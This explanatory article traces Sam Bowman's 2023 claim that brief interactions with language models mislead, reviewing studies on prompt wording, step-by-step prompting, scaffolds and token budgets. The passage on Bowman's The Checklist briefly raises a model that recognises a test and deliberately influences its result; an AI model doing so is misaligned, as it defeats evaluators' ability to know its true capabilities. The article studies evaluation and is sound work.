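# "Brief interactions with LLMs are often misleading": Sam Bowman's claim and how it has been tested

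## What Bowman claimed in 2023 and why

"Brief interactions with LLMs are often misleading" is the last of the eight claims in Sam Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bowman's claim is that a short trial of one is often poor evidence of what it can do. The model may fail at a task despite having the skill, or succeed without having it.

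When the essay came out in April 2023, Bowman held a tenured post in linguistics, computer science and data science at New York University and also worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to his university page, he had been on leave since the summer of 2022 and spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, a larger role than the sabbatical described by The Next Platform (2023), a trade outlet for high-performance computing. He wrote the essay for advocates, policymakers and scholars from other fields who had started paying attention after ChatGPT's release four months earlier. He took all his evidence from earlier work and presented the eight claims as views fairly widely shared among the people building these models, mostly in private labs. The section on brief interactions is three paragraphs long.

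A *prompt* is the text that someone gives a model, including instructions and any examples. A *capability* is something a model can do under some feasible set-up, which may be more than it does in one trial. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show a capability by changing the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more computation or training the model further. Researchers usually compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

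### The claim in both directions

Bowman argued that when a model fails at a task, this is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill or knowledge, because models often fail at a request and then carry it out once the user rewords it slightly. He also made the stronger claim that once a user finds a suitable prompt, the model will often do the task consistently across many instances. If this is right, the failures came from how the request was worded, and the later successes are not luck.

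Bowman also argued that even if one model fails at a task every time, that is "far from sufficient evidence" that no other model can do it.

Bowman was just as cautious about successes. He wrote that one success is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked that success for a demonstration. His example was a set of published unicorn drawings that a private version of GPT-4 had produced by writing graphics code, although its training had included no images. His caption called the demonstration "potentially cherry-picked". He also warned that a model may have memorised a specific example from its training text, or learned a shortcut that happens to work on similar examples, without the reasoning that would carry over to new ones. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell (2023), also applied the point to both failures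 and successes, and he gave a better example than the unicorn. GPT-4 could "solve" programming-contest questions that had appeared online before its training data ended, but not questions posted even a week later.

Later writers on testing often use the term *elicitation gap* for the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score when well elicited. Bowman wrote in the essay of finding ways to "elicit" a behaviour, but he did not use the later term or quantify how much a casual test might miss.

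### Why wording should matter at all

Bowman's explanation begins with how developers build the models. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a neural network takes in text one word at a time and predicts the next word. The training procedure adjusts the network so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. The resulting model continues text, so if a user gives it an instruction, it will tend to carry on writing the instruction. To get a translation, the user has to write an unfinished sentence whose natural ending is the answer, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is".

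Developers therefore add *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions and, in newer systems, to use tools. The essay covers two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to match good human demonstrations of a task. In reinforcement learning, they strengthen or weaken particular behaviours based on which responses people judge to be better. Bowman thought these methods produce useful systems but can't guarantee appropriate behaviour in every plausible situation, or even make a model *try* to behave as appropriately as its skills allow.

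So instruction-following is, in Bowman's phrase, "grafted onto" the model, using "highly imperfect tools". When a request fails, the model may lack the skill, or its training to follow instructions may not have worked for that kind of request, and the tester sees the same bad answer either way. Examining the model's internals doesn't settle which. Another of his eight claims is that experts cannot yet interpret the inner workings of LLMs, and as of early 2023 no technique could show in a satisfactory way what knowledge a model was using when it produced an answer. Bowman hedged his explanation (models are sensitive to wording "in part because of this") and cited no experiment that isolates the mechanism. The explanation is plausible, but the case for the claim doesn't really depend on it, since one can observe that rewording changes results without knowing why.

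In early 2023, most people tried models by typing questions into a chat window. Bowman expected companies to move on to *agents*, models that work through a task in repeated steps, usually with tools. He thought agents would increasingly face unfamiliar situations created by their own earlier actions, which would make their behaviour harder to predict. A short trial is presumably an even worse guide to how an agent will behave, though Bowman did not draw that conclusion.

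### "Let's think step by step"

Bowman's clearest example of a failure that disappears comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The example is now dated, but much later argument relies on it.

The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. The researchers gave it a question followed by the sentence "Let's think step by step", and let it write. They then fed the question and the model's own reasoning back to it with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed as the answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Both benchmarks look different again once other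 prompts for the same model come in:

| What the prompt contained | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with the reasoning written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Every row uses the same underlying network. Someone who wrote eight examples and stopped at the second row would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic, and someone who stopped at the third would still have underrated it. With the single sentence, the model outscored an earlier GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned for GSM8K (33%), but not that same system with an added program for checking answers (55%).

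Kojima and colleagues also tried sixteen different sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5%, a bare "Let's think" 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" 45.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no sentence. Only sentences that prompt the model to write out its reasoning helped, but scores varied by 33 points among them, and the ranking would have been hard to guess beforehand.

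One of their comparisons calls for more caution than it usually gets, because much of the apparent gain came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. In a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after four people have flipped it or left it alone, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4% with step-by-step reasoning. But this is a yes-or-no question, and 12.8% is far below what guessing would score. When the researchers replaced the cue for the final answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without step-by-step reasoning and 87.8% with it. The same change barely affects the MultiArith result, where step-by-step reasoning still raises accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3%.

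The prompt helped small models little or not at all, and it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Bowman wrote that the prompt can lead a model to "perform well on entire categories" of problems. This fits MultiArith better than GSM8K, where the model still got about six in ten problems wrong.

Developers have since begun fine-tuning models for step-by-step reasoning, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which presents the sentence as a step in the history of prompting. The gains shrank accordingly. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that, with all models combined, the largest improvement from step-by-step prompting on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues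 (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to eight models, 25 times each per prompt. Some were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering without being asked. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised the scores of two reasoning models by 2.9 and 3.1 points and lowered the score of a third by 3.3. It also made them take 20 to 80% longer. It still helped the ordinary models somewhat, by 13.5 points at best, but many of them already reasoned in writing when the prompt didn't specify how to answer.

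This particular sentence no longer reveals much, but the general problem may still exist in a different form. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references. In one conversation, the model spent under five seconds and gave a wrong count of 77. In a new conversation, it spent about 400 seconds and counted correctly. This is a single anecdote, but a user who had stopped after the first conversation would have been misled for much the same reason as in 2022.

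### What testers can and cannot conclude

Researchers did not discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step until several months after its broad release, so its developers had released it without knowing about one of its most important abilities. Bowman generalised from this that no known evaluation or analysis procedure could rule out users finding a way to elicit some important behaviour unknown to the developers. This argument appears in section 9.3, within a closing discussion that he labelled more speculative than the eight claims. The problem remained in 2024, when *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* listed an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of testing.

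In Section 9.5, Bowman acknowledged some evidence on the other side. Many sound studies, he granted, show LLMs failing at language and commonsense tasks, some of them simple, even when the testers had made good-faith attempts to get good behaviour. In some areas, such as the handling of negation, the failures looked to him like systematic weaknesses, and he saw few grounds for predicting whether or when they would go away. He also wrote that positive results on well-designed measures are "much more reliable than negative results", an asymmetry that needs to be tested separately. This is compatible with his warning about single successes because it applies only to well-designed measures, such as a benchmark with many items that the model cannot have memorised, and not to a single drawing of a unicorn.

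The essay doesn't explain how to tell a real weakness from a failure that a better prompt would fix. Section 9.5 allows that a weakness may be real if the model fails after a good-faith effort to get it to succeed, but section 9.3 implies that nobody can be sure, because the next user may find a prompt that works. Bowman offered no rule for how much effort is enough, which is the main gap in the argument for a reader who has to base a decision on a failed test.

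### Before and after the essay

Part of the claim is older than ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that researchers in his field had become so wary of hype that they described current systems as weaker than they were. One of his examples was a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered passages in a reading-comprehension benchmark in ways that misled models but not people. The best model they studied scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two altered test sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, but researchers still cited the 2017 failures as facts about "current deep learning systems".

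He also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have run with almost the same code, scored 96%.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was a deliberate attempt to trick that model or one like it. He proposed no matching rule for successes, and he explained in a footnote that this was deliberate. Developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to eliminate failures, so a reported failure goes out of date faster. He was clear that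 hype does real harm, but he also worried about underclaiming, partly for a tactical reason. He thought a company that can see its system working would stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, including when they warn that it is harmful.

The 2023 essay cites this paper only for the point that one model's consistent failure is weak evidence about other models. The rule of thumb doesn't cover how the tester phrased the request. The work on prompting added that point, which extended the argument from outdated models to any model, including the newest.

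Bowman has since restated the claim, arguably in stronger terms, by applying it to long efforts to elicit a capability as well as brief interactions. In Bowman and Schiefer's *Intelligence Testing*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer asked how confident he would be that a capability was absent after his team had spent a lot of time trying to elicit it and failed. "Not very," he answered. He allowed that there is some theoretical reason for confidence, but said that even a fairly good job of elicitation is a large project and easy to get wrong. He was also lukewarm about an alternative, training the model on examples of the task to see whether it picks up the skill. A model trained on a great many phishing emails, say, may just repeat the template, while a poor result after training on only a handful doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

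Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), a long post about what an AI developer would need to do to keep advanced systems safe, applies the same doubt to safety planning. He wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities need a buffer, so that they trigger before the danger is real. Otherwise, a company might train a model under moderate security and decide afterwards that it had needed more. He expected these buffers to become unsustainable once AI speeds up progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, and he wanted developers to assess every significant advance they learn of, including new behaviour that users discover, because many would call for new tests. He also expected elicitation to go wrong in "far more ways" with superhuman models. For example, a model that recognises a test may be able to influence the result on purpose, a problem that the 2023 section on brief interactions does not cover.

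## Rewording the question

The step-by-step sentence was a fairly large intervention, because it changed what a model wrote before it answered. Most differences between users' prompts are smaller. One person asks *which* word rhymes with "cat", another asks *what* word does, and neither expects the choice to matter. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much results change when someone rewords or reformats a request but keeps its meaning. If it is high, Bowman's warning applies to nearly every short trial, because the tester has tried only one of many equally sensible phrasings.

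### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of prompts the same and varied their colons, spaces, capital letters and numbering style. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats that a user might plausibly choose and measured the gap between the best and worst-performing formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models still showed the effect, and how well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

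Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewording instructions in *State of What Art?*. For most of their tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write a large set of paraphrases of the instruction, which they checked by hand. They covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million instances. The ranking of the models changed with the wording. On one task, T0pp, an older open model, came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. In a request for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's score by 28 points on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's score by 46.

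Some of their scores are oddly low. One task was to pick which of two words rhymes with a third, so random guessing would get half the answers right. Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B scored 74% with their best paraphrase but averaged 17% and 15% across all paraphrases. For text-davinci-002, the model in the step-by-step experiments, changing a comma to a colon raised the score from 8% to 85%. As in the coin puzzle of Kojima and colleagues, when scores were below chance, the model probably replied in a form the scoring script did not accept, or answered some other question.

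Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, such as a new line, a comma or a hash sign. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points on three small open models, by 16 on a much larger Llama model, and by 46 on GPT-4o. Much of GPT-4o's range comes from two characters. It scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, but between 61% and 79% with the other 28. The effect was smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same four open models varied by only about 2 to 10 points.

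### Wrong answers and wrong marking

These studies all used scoring rules that can mark a correct answer wrong. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. Su and colleagues had to write a new pattern for extracting GPT-4o's answers because the standard one did not work correctly on its replies.

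Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, a template being the fixed text around a question. The templates differed in their instructions and, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, in their option labels and requested reply format. The researchers then compared two ways of scoring.

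The older way to score answers is rigid matching. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, a program counts the option the model rates most likely as its answer, so the model never writes a reply. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the program counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". The alternative is to have the tested model write a reply and a second model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in most of the experiments) judge whether it matches the correct answer, given the question.

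On ARC-Challenge, rigid matching gave Google's Gemma-2 scores from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates, roughly how far a typical template's score lies from the average, was 28 percentage points. With the judge, it was half a percentage point, around an average of 90%. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means two templates put the models in the same order and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

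A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid program already treated algebraically equivalent answers as equal, and it found about as little sensitivity as the judge did. When Hua and colleagues used the judge to rescore an older model, Llama-2-7B, its average rose from 37% to 56% and its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02. The 2023 measurements used models from the same family, so the same artefact may well account for much of the sensitivity they found.

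This is strong evidence against the most dramatic figures in the earlier work, but it gives less support to the broader conclusion that prompt sensitivity is mostly a product of bad scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same four open models reached a rank correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the scorer also changed the test, because the judge, unlike rigid matching, requires a written reply. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write.

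Su and colleagues also have some evidence that the separator between examples affects how a model processes its input, as well as how a script reads the output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values, asked for the value of one key, and measured *attention*, the weight that the network places on each part of its input. Attention to the right key was 25% higher when a new line separated the examples instead of a space.

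A judge is also a model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items, each under two versions of the judging instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after the researchers allowed for how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the judge's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 points. The problem is probably worse when the judge isn't given the correct answer. The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues was given it, and its verdicts closely matched those of human markers.

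### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues had three students mark 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the students' majority verdict was the same under every template, either always right or always wrong. The researchers took this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. But for the other 27%, the verdict changed with the template, and this happened for nearly half the questions from GPQA Diamond. The models always wrote their most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

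| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid matching | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same human mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations cover four open models in the first three rows and all seven models for MATH. The last column covers one model per benchmark.

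Twelve out of twelve is a demanding standard, since a single slip is enough to miss it. The MATH templates also came with different solved examples, so the 68% figure doesn't reflect wording alone. A small model like Gemma-2 is probably guessing at many GPQA Diamond questions, and a small change to the prompt may be enough to change its guess.

Even so, a person making a quick trial sees single answers. An average over hundreds of questions can stay about the same after rewording because the answers that change from right to wrong roughly cancel those that change from wrong to right. Someone who asks one question gets a right or wrong answer and can't tell whether another phrasing would have reversed it. As Bowman said, quick trials can mislead in both directions, since some of the successes are as fragile as the failures.

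Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models from two families. The interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. This fits badly with Bowman's stronger claim that one good prompt will often work across a whole task. The claim suits "Let's think step by step", but an ordinary paraphrase that corrects the answer to one question may make the answer to another wrong.

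### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all of those in the studies by Hua and colleagues and their predecessors, and most were small to begin with. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two leading models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, they recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging version, averaged over the benchmarks:

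| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |

Romanou and colleagues concluded that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. For Opus 4.5, that holds for typos and similar damage, but paraphrasing barely lowered its score. GPT-5's score fell more, though the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, which probably makes it look worse than it is. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, so human rewording could lower scores more. People also make typos when they try out a chatbot, so the typo results are relevant to a casual trial even if they have little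 to do with wording.

Rankings remained fragile among the study's six open models, where a single change altered the order in 63% of cases. Individual answers also flipped between right and wrong from one version of a question to another, which accounted for over a quarter of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models. That figure is an upper bound because the researchers ran each version only once, so some of the flips may be chance.

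Reasoning models appear less sensitive to rewording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from past papers of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku used three prompts: the question alone, an instruction to act as an expert and eliminate the wrong options one by one, and a demand for a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a prompt to matter, and the models may have seen some of these papers in training. But two small models that scored between 57% and 63% also showed no significant difference, although their results were too noisy to prove that the prompts were equivalent.

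One of those small models scored between 53% and 70% on a single 77-question exam, depending on the prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, its scores varied by less than two percentage points. Some apparent prompt sensitivity is noise from a small sample, and a person who tries a handful of questions has a much smaller sample than 77.

There is little evidence yet on the models of late 2026, and none of it concerns right and wrong answers. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a creature from another planet, using six wordings of the request, and scores the results for novelty. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across the wordings, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. In a comparison with two other models, Astra came last under one wording and first under another. These averages are based on ten responses per wording, and some of the wordings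 add content, such as the statement that the creature "evolved" on its planet. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models' choices after 262 decision prompts were reworded, but it tests what models choose to do, not what they can do. Wording may still matter more for open-ended requests than for exam questions, though two studies are weak evidence for that.

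### A note that the task is learnable

In June 2026 Fulcrum Research tested a different kind of addition to a prompt, on a task that takes an agent many steps. The task, which Fulcrum had introduced in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, is to work out the preferences of a hidden judge. The agent writes a prompt, and a second model uses it to produce poems. The judge, a third model, scores the poems against a rubric that the agent never sees. The agent uses the scores to revise its prompt and tries again. Each scored poem uses one unit of a fixed budget. At the end, the researchers evaluate the agent's final prompt on new samples.

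With a budget of 1,000 scores, GPT-5.5 reached 0.133 on Fulcrum's normalised scale. The researchers then added a short note to its instructions, telling it that it could learn the task from the feedback, that some prompt would get nearly perfect scores (about 9 on the judge's scale), and that a score of about 4 was far from the best possible. With the note, GPT-5.5 reached 0.412, and Claude Opus 4.6 also improved. In longer runs, Opus with this note and some general advice on method used no more of its budget but wrote about 1.3 times as much, so it seems to have thought more per score.

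It is debatable whether this counts as rewording, because a paraphrase keeps the content of a request, while this note adds true information that the agent had no way of knowing beforehand. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the paraphrase studies. Fulcrum also tried a long instruction to make a real effort, with nothing specific about the task, and found no benefit. That suggests the improvement came from the information rather than the encouragement.

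However, the note contained nothing about what the judge liked. GPT-5.5 still had to discover that itself within the same budget, and it did so far more successfully. A tester who had stopped at 0.133 would have underrated it, at least on this one artificial task. So the experiment is good evidence for Bowman's claim about failures, though we can learn little from it about sensitivity to phrasing.

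The note is harder to use on a new problem. Fulcrum had grounds for telling the agent that a near-perfect score was possible, because it had designed the task. Other testers often don't know whether a good solution exists, so they can't honestly promise one. A low score may then mean that the task is beyond the model, or only that the model settled for a poor solution too soon.

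## More tools and more computing time

Fulcrum's note changed only what the agent read at the start. Testers can also change the program around the model and how much computing the model may use.

A *scaffold* is the program that gives a model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, that the model may read and write in one attempt. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so it uses tokens quickly, and budgets of several million are now common. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

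### Good and bad scaffolds

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published an early estimate of the elicitation gap for agents. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including coding, repairing servers and answering questions, with 500,000 tokens per task. In a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which had OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step, while a second model, trained on human ratings, picked the best. This agent reached 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant.

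METR read this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The 5% is probably too low, since the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They had struggled to raise the score with a better scaffold, but two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one with the same GPT-4.

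In February 2026, a METR researcher tested whether models reach longer time horizons with commercial scaffolds than with the ones METR normally uses. The commercial scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR normally uses ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, or Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before the program carries one out. The researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

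Some of the failures came from using a product outside its normal setting. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering more help, although there was no user. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the commercial scaffolds were compared with what was probably the better of these two default scaffolds for each model.

Four months later, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reported much larger effects. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of its questions to five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, another had the model write a full plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder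 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs that a software defect interrupted. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own published software could not read, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If the interrupted runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The two figures are rough bounds. The gap would be 14 points if Opus would have failed every interrupted run, and 28 if it would have done as well on them as on the rest.

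The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor, so the tools may account for part of the 28 points. The two structured scaffolds are easier to compare because they had the same tools. They helped Opus about equally, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the three roles. Starace had also switched reasoning off for all five models to control costs, contrary to the original plan. Planning in a scaffold may partly replace that reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller in normal use.

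METR's and Starace's results are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well for the models in question and found little left to gain. Starace also included scaffolds that suited a model badly, which scored much lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier GAIA questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. Someone who builds a quick agent to try out a model is more likely to get a poor match like this than one of METR's defaults, so a failure in a home-made scaffold is weak evidence about the model.

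### Raising the budget

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they reached 500,000 tokens. This was typical for a while. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and a larger token budget mostly added cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that larger budgets began to help with the models of late 2025, at least for hacking tasks.

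For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long session with a summary so the model can continue. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so the expense came from running many tasks several times each.

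Success rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrated this with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score about 17% at 10 million tokens and would need about 2.4 billion to reach 60%. Its score would also fall to zero just above 1 million tokens, so the pattern can only hold over a limited range.

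A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a model's time horizon. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take people longer also took more tokens, roughly in proportion, though with a lot of variation. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

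For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the estimated time horizon at 80% success rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A tester who keeps the same modest budget from year to year may therefore underrate each new model more than the one before.

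### Outside hacking

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work to other fields. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks in a single ReAct-style scaffold. Each model made five separate attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In both, it could submit and revise its answer up to 999 times, but the program ended the attempt if the model kept repeating itself. In one condition the model received feedback on whether each submission was right, while in the other it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

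The benchmarks were FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields), TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against doctors' criteria). The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the budget in the experiment:

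| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Gain when told if right | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 points | 8.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
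| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by such different amounts. The TerminalBench budget grew by little more than a third, which makes scores there look as if they have almost reached their limit. Per doubling of the budget, they rose by about 2.8 points, close to the 3.5 on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the experiment stopped. AISI's later post can report gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because its comparison starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range used in published tests. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied greatly between models.

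HealthBench is the clearest evidence against a general rule that more computing reveals more ability. Scores hardly changed when the token budget grew more than 600-fold, because every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the grading had reached its limit or the scaffold did not suit the task.

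METR repeated its Claude Code measurement on software tasks with Opus 4.5 at 32 million tokens, because 8 million might have been too few. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. If AISI's pattern for hacking held here, quadrupling the tokens should have made a visible difference. METR tested only one model in one scaffold, but AISI has cited METR's results as a reason to doubt that the pattern holds for all software tasks.

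### Knowing when an answer is right

Much of the benefit of a large budget depends on someone recognising a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points over the first submission when models were told whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points against 12.7), and feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

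A programmer's agent often gets this kind of feedback in real use, because it can run the code and see whether the tests pass. A proof checker provides it for formal mathematics. But someone who asks a hard question about history or medicine usually doesn't know enough to tell the model that its first four answers were wrong. In all of AISI's hacking tests, the model received confirmation when it succeeded, so the rise from 2 hours to 14 may not carry over to work where success is harder to see.

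Even in the condition without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model had settled on it. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it.

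Splitting a budget between several fresh attempts raises the same issue. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget included at least one success 61% of the time. On HealthBench, the share of tasks with a response above a quality threshold rose from 50% to 78%. So the models could give better medical answers than a single long attempt showed, but a patient who received all ten would have to work out which to trust. The newest models gained less from fresh attempts, and three of them did slightly worse with them on FrontierMath.

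A test that gives a model a large computing budget and judges its results perfectly can therefore count a success that the model's user could never have picked out.

### One model, 70% and 100%

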